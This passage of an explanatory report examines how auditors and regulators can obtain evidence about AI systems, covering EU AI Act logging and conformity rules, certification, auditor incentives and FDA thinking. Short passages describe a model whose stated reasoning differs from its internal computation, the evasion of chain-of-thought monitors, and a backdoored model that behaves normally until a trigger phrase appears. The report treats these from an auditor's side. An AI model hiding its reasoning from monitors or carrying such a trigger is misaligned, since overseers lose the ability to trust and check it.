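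An explanation requested from the system afterwards is even weaker evidence. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced the internal steps by which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached the sum, its answer instead described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

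Written reasoning arguably deserves more weight when the task is hard. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that a model has difficulty hiding its steps when it can't solve a problem without writing them out. A model can split $70 into two payments without writing out any steps, so this argument offers little reassurance to the auditor of the refund.

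All these models are several generations old by December 2026, and the percentages may be quite different for current ones. An auditor with access to the model being audited could run the hint experiment on it. Without that test, the auditor can best use the model's reasoning as leads to check against the other records.

### The AI Act's logging duties

Three articles of the EU's AI Act deal with logs.

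| Article | Who | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control | Appropriate to the system's purpose, at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

The logging requirements in *Article 12* cover only high-risk systems. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk under Annex I, which covers regulated products. An agent that only refunds fees is probably not high-risk, in which case the Act would not require the bank to keep these logs.

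Where the duty applies, the system must log events relevant to three purposes: spotting risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the product after sale, and letting deployers monitor its operation. The article sets no format or level of detail, and it doesn't mention prompts, retrieved documents, tool calls or model versions. It lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result.

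The retention rule, as reproduced in the law firm Mishcon's *Article 19*, doesn't specify when the six months begin. The customer in the refund case complained seven months after the payment, so a company that kept its logs for only six months would already have deleted them. Providers that are financial institutions must keep the logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires, which supervisors may want to see. None of the three articles requires anyone to keep an old model available for reruns.

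Engineers have begun to turn the law's requirements into specific records to keep. *Record-Keeping*, a guide for developers, recommends a log of each time the model runs, unique identifiers for datasets, and a run identifier that lets someone reconstruct how the model was built. The guide is voluntary, but it is far easier to apply than Article 12.

### Two draft standards

Standards bodies are drafting two documents to supply the missing detail. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft international standard 24970, covers logging in general. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (May 2026), European draft prEN 18229-1, builds on it and relates it to the AI Act.

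Neither draft is final. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the international draft had reached its last formal stage and the European one had gone out for comment. The Luxembourg government's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) still listed both as under development in July. The planned European publication dates are 30 May and 14 June 2027, which would leave providers about six months before the first logging duties apply. Following the European text would create a legal presumption of compliance only after it was cited in the EU's Official Journal.

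The international draft describes a log entry as typically containing a timestamp, the source, a code for the type of event, the data itself and a severity level. One example it gives of an event is a person overriding the system. The draft prescribes no fixed structure and leaves the choice of events to a risk assessment, but the provider must explain and justify that choice in the technical documentation, so an auditor can challenge it. The draft's introduction acknowledges that developers can't fully know what is worth logging until the system is running.

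*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, reports that the required log contents include error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps. These would show a payment that timed out. The disputed refund raised no error because all the software worked as intended, so an auditor could reconstruct it only if the provider had chosen to log ordinary requests and payments in full.

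CEN's draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct a "sufficient account" of how the system was functioning. An account is sufficient if an authority or provider can use it to verify that the system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This is less demanding than reconstructing one refund, since the agent could meet both conditions and still have paid $35 too much. The draft would still help with the refund because it counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an "event", so a missing approval could count as one. It would also help by requiring the provider, if a possible harm is irreversible, to keep logs until someone can identify and attribute the harm, however long that takes.

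### Privacy, volume and tampering

A complete trail contains a customer's name, her account details and anything else she typed, which may include details of her health or divorce. European data protection law requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and Article 19's six-month minimum does not apply where that law provides otherwise. Removing identities solves the privacy problem, but nobody can find the customer's record when she complains. A better compromise is to replace her name with a code and store the key separately, where few people can access it. The record is still personal data while the key exists, so the bank needs a deletion date for both.

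Text records take little storage. If each full record took 50 kilobytes, six months of records from the advisory chatbot, at 12,000 queries a day, would take about 110 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Auditors have to rely on samples and searches, because reading all 2.2 million records at two minutes each would take about 73,000 hours. ISO/IEC warns that logging can also slow a system down, and requires the documentation to specify how the system handles failures such as a full log. The safe response to such a failure, for an agent that moves money, is to stop operating.

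Records are worth little if the company can quietly rewrite them. The standard protection is a hash chain, in which the fingerprint of each record also depends on the fingerprint before it:

hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes a log entry, its fingerprint, or hash, changes, and so does every later one. A company that controls the whole log could recompute them all, so it should deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider every day. It can still delete personal data when the law requires, provided it stores the fingerprints separately from the records. It should also add a random value to each record before hashing and delete that value along with the record. Otherwise, someone could recover a short record by guessing its contents and checking each guess against the fingerprint.

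A hash chain can't reveal an action that the system never logged. To find such an action, the auditor needs records that the agent doesn't write, such as the bank's payment ledger. Every refund in the ledger should have a matching entry in the agent's log, and any refund without one is an action that the agent, or someone using its access, took without logging it.

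## Which outside auditors and certificates do regulators recognise?

A company with good tests and complete logs may still need an outsider to verify them. It can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the first international management standard for AI. So far these certificates have little legal effect, mainly because they cover the company, while legal requirements usually apply to the product.

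### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks by which a company runs its AI. *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, from the UK's accreditation service, UKAS, lists leadership, risk management, operational controls and performance evaluation among the areas the standard covers. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, notes that an organisation can do all this well and still deploy a biased hiring model.

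The certifier checks the client's practice as well as its paperwork. In July 2025, ISO published a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for certifiers (ISO, 2025). NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation board, reproduces the standard's clauses. In the first stage of the audit, the certifier studies the design of the management system. In the second, it checks whether the client follows its policies and has met its objectives.

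Suppose a bank sets an objective for its chatbot to answer 98% of fee questions correctly. The certifier should check whether the bank met it, but the bank chose the 98%, wrote the questions and marked the answers. The audit methods in the checklist are interviews, observation and review of records, so the certifier may never ask the chatbot a question.

Each auditor needs at least four years' work in IT or data protection, at least one year's work related to AI, and 24 hours of audit training. That is probably enough to judge whether a bank follows its procedures, but it is limited preparation for judging how the bank tested a model. If a client wants to withhold source code or raw data, the certifier can go ahead only if it decides that it can do an adequate audit without them.

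A certificate normally runs for three years, with a surveillance audit every year. The client must report major changes to its management system, but the listed examples do not include a new model. A bank could replace the model behind its chatbot twice and keep a valid certificate.

The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, notes that a management system certification audit "is not a legal compliance audit".

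An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not prove compliance with the EU AI Act either. Article 17 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, and BSI (2026), a British certifier, finds that existing standards do not match that requirement as written. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does not cover the compliance strategy that Article 17 requires. BSI sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so it had no obvious reason to understate their value, though it will presumably sell services for the replacement standard too. ISO/IEC 42006 is even further from proof of compliance, because it governs certifiers and provides no evidence about their clients' AI.

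### Accreditation, designation and safe harbours

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks the certifiers. UKAS gave BSI its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, and by March 2026 BSI also had accreditation from the American and Dutch bodies. UKAS ran a pilot with seven certifiers in a first group and twelve in a second. It has since finished the pilot and now handles applications routinely. Accreditation is a reason to trust that a certifier is competent and impartial, but it doesn't widen what the certificate covers.

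When a public authority designates a private assessor, the assessor's verdict has a role in a legal procedure. American approval of radio-frequency devices works roughly this way. Private auditors collect and judge the evidence about each device, and the public authority judges only the auditors (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024, *Public vs Private Bodies*). The EU's notified bodies will have a similar role for some AI systems. In the United States, designation for AI is mostly still under study. Brown reports that Virginia passed a law in April 2026 ordering a commission to assess whether a framework for "independent verification organizations" is feasible, with a report due by 1 November.

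A safe harbour is a legal presumption that a company complies if it follows a particular standard. The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* explains that European AI standards will provide this presumption. Like the draft logging standard, they will do so only once the Official Journal cites them. A provider gains the presumption by following the standard, and a certificate helps only as evidence that it did. The standard written for Article 17, EN 18286, had not been published or cited as of July 2026, so following it did not yet give providers the presumption.

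With a safe harbour, as with a fixed pass mark, companies know in advance what will satisfy the regulator. But the presumption it creates is only as reliable as the standard behind it. If the standard covers only management processes, the regulator can reasonably presume good management, but not that the chatbot is accurate.

### An opinion on one system

Brown proposes instead that an independent professional give an opinion on a specific claim about a specific system, under the IAASB's standard ISAE 3000. The auditor can give reasonable assurance, stating that the claim holds, or limited assurance, stating only that they found nothing to suggest it is wrong.

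The EU's Digital Services Act requires large online platforms to undergo independent audits. Brown writes that the European Commission modelled the audit method on ISAE 3000 and asked for reasonable assurance. Auditors handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but they struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved because there were hardly any agreed criteria and each firm had to develop its own.

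Brown's firm, BABL AI, audits algorithms and lobbied for this approach, which makes the conclusion that the framework "held" somewhat less credible. The admission about criteria is more persuasive, and it matches the critiques of audit reports under the same law.

### Britain tries to build a profession

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) starts from the complaint that buyers can't tell good AI auditors from bad ones. Britain had an estimated 524 companies in the AI assurance market, but none of the existing certificates of competence in the field came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. Auditors also reported that clients often withheld the information they needed.

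The government considered three remedies: certifying individual auditors, certifying their methods, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individual auditors. It argued that certifying methods could imply a consensus on best practice that doesn't exist, and that there were too few standards for accrediting firms. It left certification of AI products out of scope. This order is defensible, but it postpones the question of whether the product works, which is the one regulators most want answered.

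Two institutions followed in 2026. In January the government announced a Centre for AI Measurement at the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which NPL says will help develop and validate technical tools for assurance. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement in government-backed AI assurance*, puts the investment at £10.5 million. DSIT's contract notice, *Centre for AI Measurement*, gives an estimated term of four years from April.

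In June the government launched a consortium led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT. Its first-year tasks include a voluntary code of ethics, a process for registering practitioners, a skills framework, and a list of the information auditors need from clients. AI auditing is likely to be the first candidate for professional certification, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

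Progress has been slow. Under the roadmap, an £11 million innovation fund was also due to take applications in spring 2026, but techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting in late September, still describes the fund as opening. *One year on* also reports that the field has no agreed skills framework or professional body. The roadmap does not give an auditor's opinion legal force.

### Singapore tests applications

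Singapore has put more of its effort into testing. AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a voluntary testing framework and software toolkit that companies use to check their own systems against a set of governance principles. It sets no pass marks, so its reports show a regulator what a company tested but not whether the results are good enough.

In February 2025 the AI Verify Foundation began a Global AI Assurance Pilot. According to the UK government's roadmap, it pairs assurance providers with organisations that deploy generative AI applications. Deployers that join agree to give testers access, which is one of the problems in Britain that the pairing addresses. The testers examined whole applications, sometimes checking intermediate steps as well as final answers.

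Test data was a major difficulty because ready-made test sets rarely suited a particular application. Testers had to create realistic and hostile cases for each one. Many also used language models to mark the answers, which saved time, but they had to check the marks carefully against human judgement.

Singapore hasn't ignored management certificates. It has adopted ISO/IEC 42006 as a national standard, as the Singapore Standards eShop's *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) records.

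### The client chooses, pays and briefs the auditor

In most of these arrangements, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor and supplies much of the evidence. An auditor who gives a company a failing result may therefore lose its business.

Auditors can have a strong financial incentive to pass a bad system. Suppose an auditor makes $200,000 a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years if the client's system passes. Failing the system would cost the auditor $1 million. If the chance of being caught passing a bad system is 2%, failing it makes financial sense only if being caught would cost more than $50 million. This overstates the problem, since most auditors have consciences and reputations, but few small AI audit firms have $50 million to lose if they are caught.

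ISO/IEC 42006 limits certifiers' conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them. A certifier can't advise its certification clients on managing AI, information security, data protection or risk, and can't perform their internal audits under another name. The people who carry out the audit can't also decide whether to grant the certificate. But the client still chooses the certifier and can switch to another.

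The French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, was assessing its quality system. The certifier visited eight times between 1998 and 2008, announcing each visit in advance, and French inspectors did not uncover the fraud until 2010. European law now requires unannounced audits of medical device makers. An auditor can cheaply do the same with a chatbot by posing as an ordinary customer and questioning the live system without telling the bank.

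### Public appointment, rotation and licensing

The most direct remedy is for a public body to appoint the auditor. Stein and colleagues compare the usual strengths and weaknesses of each arrangement.

| Auditor | Incentive | Capacity | Access to sensitive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Answers to public scrutiny | Inflexible | Legal mandate and security clearance |
| Private firm appointed by a public body | Good work brings reappointment | Slow tendering | Depends on clearance |
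| Private firm chosen by the client | Leniency brings reappointment | Flexible | Depends on clearance |

These types are idealised. Stein and colleagues note that many publicly appointed auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for example because they also do consulting work.

The best evidence for publicly appointing auditors is a two-year experiment that Duflo and colleagues ran on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, which Stein and colleagues cite. Under the old system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors then reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show that appointment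 alone would have worked. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about whether a chatbot is fair.

Public appointment is expensive and slow. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies auditing advanced AI could need hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US. They recommend that public bodies be directly involved in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's internals, and that private firms under public oversight handle governance audits, security audits and tests without that access. They base this on nine auditing regimes, in which public bodies did more of the work where the potential harm was greater and the information more sensitive. They did not measure which regimes worked best, so the pattern is better evidence of what governments tend to do than of what they should do.

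Rotating auditors is cheaper. In the calculation above, an auditor in its last year with a client has only $200,000 to lose by being honest, so honesty pays if exposure would cost the auditor more than $10 million. In accounting, the EU generally makes listed companies change audit firms after ten years, while the US requires only the lead partner to change, every five years. But a new auditor has to learn the client's systems from scratch and may miss things its predecessor would have noticed. In AI, the few firms with the right skills might also swap clients.

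Licensing lets a regulator set entry requirements, inspect auditors' work and remove bad auditors. It raises the chance that bad auditors are caught, which matters a great deal when that chance is 2%. But licensing requires agreement on what a competent AI auditor should know. The UK government thought it premature to set up a regulated industry body immediately. Strict entry rules could also let the large accounting firms dominate the market, and these firms know how to audit but don't necessarily know how to test a model.

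Decades of licensing and inspection haven't removed the commercial pressure in accounting. *UK regulator warns audit firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council warned audit firms not to overhype their use of AI to sell extra services to clients. For AI audits, the most promising cheap reform is probably to have someone else repeat a random sample of the auditor's tests and publish how often the results disagree. Of the Gujarat reforms, this one needs the fewest new institutions.

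## What must be shown under European Union law?

European law will require outside assessors to check some high-risk AI products before sale, but for most high-risk uses, including credit and hiring, providers will judge their own evidence. The AI Act requires a long file of evidence but sets almost no thresholds the evidence must meet. As of December 2026, no provider has to produce this file yet.

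### What applies in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier postponed them. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to missing technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
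| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI that makes intimate images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as credit scoring |
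| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in the regulated products of Annex I |

The ban that took effect this month can cover a general image generator if prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the Omnibus's recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. To show this, a provider in practice needs test results, including results from attempts to get round its filters. The regulation does not specify what failure rate is low enough.

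High-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply to them are exempt until their design changes significantly. If one unit reaches the market in time, the exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. A lender that launches a credit assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without an evidence file, which gives companies a reason to launch early. The exemption may be short-lived for generative AI, because suppliers withdraw old models, and replacing the foundation model seems to count as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

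The Omnibus strengthened the rules on what suppliers must give the companies that build on their systems, which matters a great deal for generative AI. It left the articles on risk management, human oversight and accuracy unchanged. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the Omnibus's changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that Brussels only bought time, which is mostly right about the evidence file.

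### When a generative product is high-risk

The Act classifies a system by its intended purpose, so a generative model is not high-risk just because it is powerful. The same model can write birthday poems in one product and rank job applicants in another, and only the second product is high-risk. The provider defines the purpose through its advertising as well as its instructions.

Annex III lists high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy. The uses listed under essential services include evaluating a person's creditworthiness. A provider can argue that a system in one of these areas is exempt because it poses no significant risk, for instance if it performs only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people is never exempt.

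AI in a regulated product, such as a lift, a toy or a medical device, is high-risk if it is a safety component or the product itself, and the product requires a third-party assessment. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) excludes AI that serves only convenience, user assistance or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A system that decides whether a lift can move with its doors open would therefore be a safety component, but a chatbot that helps passengers find the right floor would not.

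### What goes into the file

| Article | What the provider must produce | Level of performance set |
|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Foreseeable risks, measures against them, and test results | Remaining risk "judged to be acceptable" |
| 10: data | Origin and preparation of the data, checks for bias and gaps | "Sufficiently representative"; free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| 11 and Annex IV: technical documentation | A file that demonstrates compliance, ready before sale and kept up to date | None of its own |
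| 14: human oversight | Tools and instructions for understanding, overriding and stopping the system | "Effectively overseen"; no error-detection rate |
| 15: accuracy and robustness | Declared accuracy, and protection against faults and attacks | "Appropriate" |
| 17: quality management | Written procedures for design, testing, data, incidents and responsibilities | None |

The most useful rule about testing is in the European Commission's *Article 9*, which requires tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. The provider must therefore choose its measure and pass mark before it sees the results, so it cannot set the pass mark just below the system's score.

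A lender might decide that its assistant may misstate the cost of a loan in at most 1% of answers. By the rule of three, 300 random tests without an error would support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the assistant meets this limit. A competitor could choose 5% and argue that this suits its purpose, and neither lender has to use a particular confidence level. The article also doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A provider that assesses itself makes that judgement first, and an authority may disagree later.

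Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A company might cite this limit to deny responsibility for faults in a model it bought. That argument would be weak if the fault is that the model gives false answers, because the company can still filter the output, restrict the topics or choose another model.

Article 10 fits generative AI less well. It requires good training, validation and test data, but most companies that build on a foundation model never see its training data. If a system involves no training of models, only the test data must meet the criteria. A company that trained nothing itself might rely on this exception, but it may not apply because someone else trained the model in the company's product. Paul and Nandy interpret the Act as making the company responsible for the layers it controls, which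 are the data for fine-tuning (further training for a specific task) and the documents the system retrieves. This interpretation is practical, but it is not a ruling.

Checking for bias may require sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health. Providers of high-risk systems already have permission to use such data, and the Omnibus extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of other systems. They must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias.

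Annex IV requires the technical file to describe how the provider developed the system, including its use of other companies' models, and to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must also explain why its performance metrics suit the system. An excerpt published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, lists the annex's later items, including changes over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale. A provider that has not applied harmonised standards must describe its own solutions in detail. Smaller companies can use a simplified form.

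Article 14 is unchanged from the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the risk of trusting it too much, disregard its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. A provider can show fairly easily that a stop button exists, but showing that someone would press it in time is harder. Paul and Nandy give the example of an agent that retrieves information, scores risk and makes a recommendation in under two seconds, too fast for a reviewer to intervene before it finishes.

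Article 15, as reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Article 15*, also requires systems to perform consistently throughout their life. The Commission must encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 15*. If a provider declares 97% accuracy and an authority measures 91% on comparable questions, the provider would need to explain the difference.

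For free text, accuracy is hard to define. An answer about a loan can quote the right interest rate and leave out the arrangement fee. The rules on robustness and cybersecurity also have legal shortcomings, according to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025). Fraunhofer FOKUS's compliance checklist, *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, includes yes/no items on whether a provider has documented its error rates and completed robustness tests, but a provider with a high error rate could tick both.

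Article 17 requires the provider to have written procedures for testing before, during and after development, for managing data, for reporting serious incidents and for assigning responsibilities to named roles. The effort can be proportionate to the provider's size. Banks can meet much of the article by following the governance rules that already apply to them under financial law.

### Who checks it

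A provider that assesses itself follows a procedure called internal control, which does not require an outsider to read its technical file before sale. The provider checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical file against the requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the file describes. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and generally registers the system in an EU database.

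A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. It examines the quality management system and the technical file, and it can demand more tests or run its own. It can access the training and test data where it needs them, and the model's parameters if every other reasonable method has failed.

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as credit, hiring and exam marking | Internal control |
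| Biometrics, with harmonised standards applied in full | The provider chooses internal control or a notified body |
| Biometrics, with standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body |
| Products in Section A of Annex I, such as lifts, toys and medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI requirements added |
| Products in Section B of Annex I, such as aircraft, cars and now machinery | The product's own law, which is due to absorb equivalent AI requirements |

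Some product laws let manufacturers assess themselves if they follow harmonised standards. The Omnibus keeps this option for products with high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards, or substitute specifications from the Commission, that cover every AI requirement. Until such standards or specifications exist, manufacturers cannot use this option, so late standards mean more work for notified bodies.

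Notified bodies also need the skills to assess the technology in question. The Omnibus creates codes that specify which technologies each body can assess, including one for generative AI and one for emerging technologies such as agents. Bodies that already assess regulated products can assess the AI in those products for a transitional period if their existing designation covered certain competence and independence requirements. They have until late January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

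The Commission's AI Office will arrange the third-party assessment itself for some systems, such as a biometric system built on a general-purpose model from the same company. The Commission assigns the assessment to a notified body, which the provider pays directly but does not choose.

Credit and hiring systems do not have to be checked by a notified body before sale. Authorities can demand the provider's file afterwards, and Paul and Nandy put the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Self-assessment is much cheaper than sending every hiring tool to a notified body, but the first independent person to read the file may be an official investigating a complaint.

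### Standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that the Commission has requested to support a law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it, their national members comment and vote, and the Commission then decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal. Once it is cited, a system that complies with the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, though authorities can rebut that presumption with evidence.

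Without a cited standard on accuracy testing, a provider such as the lender must defend its choice of test as well as its results, but with one it would mainly need to show that it followed the method.

The Commission asked for the AI standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed it, and then missed an extended deadline of August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the position:

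| Subject | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Quality management (Article 17) | Published that month; the timeline records no citation in the Official Journal |
| The other standards requested for high-risk systems | In development |
| General-purpose models | The Commission has not requested any |

The only finished standard therefore covers how a provider organises its work. Standards that define how to measure accuracy or test for bias would help auditors more, and providers will need them well before December 2027 to have time to redesign tests and collect data. If those standards are not ready, the Commission can write common specifications, which also give a presumption of conformity.

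### A credit-advice assistant

Suppose an Irish lender builds an assistant on another company's model. A customer types in her income and debts. The assistant estimates whether she can repay a €10,000 loan, then advises her and the loan officer. It is presumably high-risk because it evaluates her creditworthiness. It probably would not be high-risk if it only explained what an interest rate is.

The lender becomes the provider when it puts the assistant into service under its own name. It is also the deployer, and must assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. It can refer to relevant parts of its data protection assessment instead of repeating them.

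| Subject | What the lender can document | What only the model's owner knows |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Loan documents, fine-tuning data, test questions | The detailed training data and how the owner filtered it |
| Design | Instructions, filters, connected tools, the model version it requested | Training methods and any unannounced changes to the model |
| Risks | Failures in its own tests and in customers' conversations | Failures in the owner's internal tests and other customers' reports |
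| Accuracy | Scores on its own loan questions | Whether those questions were in the training data |
| Bias | Differences in advice between groups | Which groups the training data covers poorly |
| Security | Attempts to manipulate the assistant | Signs that someone tampered with the training data |

The owner of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of its training content. The lender can't tell from that summary whether the model learned much about Irish borrowers, but it can partly fill this gap by testing the finished assistant, ideally on questions written after the model's release.

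The lender can test for bias by changing only a customer's apparent background. Paul and Nandy propose this method because bias in generated text can appear in the tone or the amount of hedging, even without a formal yes or no. Suppose the lender creates 500 pairs of customers who are identical except for names that suggest different ethnic groups. The assistant discourages 60 customers in the first group from applying and 40 in the second. It discourages both customers in 25 pairs, so the result differs in 50 pairs, 35 against the first group and 15 against the second.

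If the names made no difference, those 50 pairs would differ only because of random variation between runs, and they should split about evenly. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The lender has good evidence of bias in this test, but Article 10 does not specify how large a gap is acceptable.

Testing is much less effective at detecting deliberate tampering. Someone could have trained the model to behave normally until a customer uses a particular phrase, and the lender could test thousands of ordinary questions without discovering this. To check for such tampering, the lender needs evidence from the owner.

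The amended Article 25 requires the lender's written agreement with the model's supplier to specify the information, technical access and other assistance the lender needs to comply. The exception for free and open-source components does not cover general-purpose models. It is unclear how the requirement applies to a lender that downloads an open-source general-purpose model without contacting its developer.

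If the lender instead turns someone else's finished AI system, such as a general chatbot, into a credit assistant, the original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and allow targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may therefore leave the lender with full responsibility and little evidence. The Omnibus adds fines for breaching Article 25 duties, so a supplier that owes this help has a reason to provide it.

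Software can reduce the work of an audit. Paul and Nandy's tool runs 43 checks, including one for whether the model owner's training summary exists in a machine-readable form, though not whether the summary is true or complete. On the two systems they studied, the tool reproduced every finding of a manual expert audit with about 75% less labour.

### Claims that a model contains no personal data

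The lender's supplier may also claim that its model contains no personal data and that European data protection law therefore does not apply to the model itself. In July 2024 the Hamburg data protection authority took roughly this view of large language models. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, rejected it as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, authorities should judge claims of anonymity case by case.

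The opinion sets two conditions. The chance of extracting the personal data of people in the training set directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the chance of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

A developer can first document the model's design, including which sources it excluded, how it removed or reduced personal data, which training methods limit memorisation, and how it filters outputs. It should also report tests against known attacks, including those that make the model repeat training text, infer whether a particular person's data was in the training set, or reconstruct that data. If the documents do not support the claim, an authority can find that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

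The opinion sets no number for "insignificant", and a low average risk would not be enough because the test applies to every person whose data the developer used. Suppose a tester tries to extract data about 3,000 people chosen at random from a training set that covers 10 million, and recovers nothing. By the rule of three, the data of up to 0.1% of the people, or 10,000, could still be vulnerable to the same attack, and a more sophisticated attack might expose more.

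The lender can try to make the model repeat personal data, but it can't run many of the stronger attacks without the model's parameters. Under the Board's opinion, a deployer should still make an appropriate assessment of whether the developer processed personal data unlawfully, considering the source of the data and any finding by a court or authority. The opinion does not bind companies directly, but the Board can issue a binding decision if a national authority doesn't follow it.

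The French authority, CNIL, followed in July 2025 with guidance on how to analyse and document a model's status. It suggests robust system-wide filters as one way to avoid processing personal data. A Court of Justice ruling that September, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, may also help deployers. The court held that data with names replaced by codes is not necessarily personal data for every recipient, because its status depends on whether the recipient can reasonably identify the people. A lender might argue that a model is anonymous in its hands even if the developer could extract names, but it would still need evidence about what its own staff and customers could extract.

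## What would satisfy a medical-device regulator?

In the United States, a medical device must "demonstrate a reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness", as the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) summarises the rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies this rule but has not decided what evidence a generative AI device would need. The fullest account of its thinking is its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

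The paper has no legal force. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and according to its disclaimer, readers should not take it as a statement of the evidence the FDA will expect in future applications. It also leaves open whether the FDA has the legal authority to do everything the paper describes. The FDA could still refuse an application from a manufacturer that followed every suggestion.

Formal FDA guidance on generative AI devices may be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance only years later. In the meantime, policy emerged from the products the FDA authorized. Manufacturers have almost no such products to learn from for generative AI.

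### Why comparison with an older device is hard

A manufacturer has three main routes to market. High-risk devices, such as pacemakers, generally need premarket approval, which usually involves clinical trials. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The 510(k) route is for devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them through 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*.

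To be equivalent, the new device must have the same intended use as the old one. If its technology differs, the difference must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

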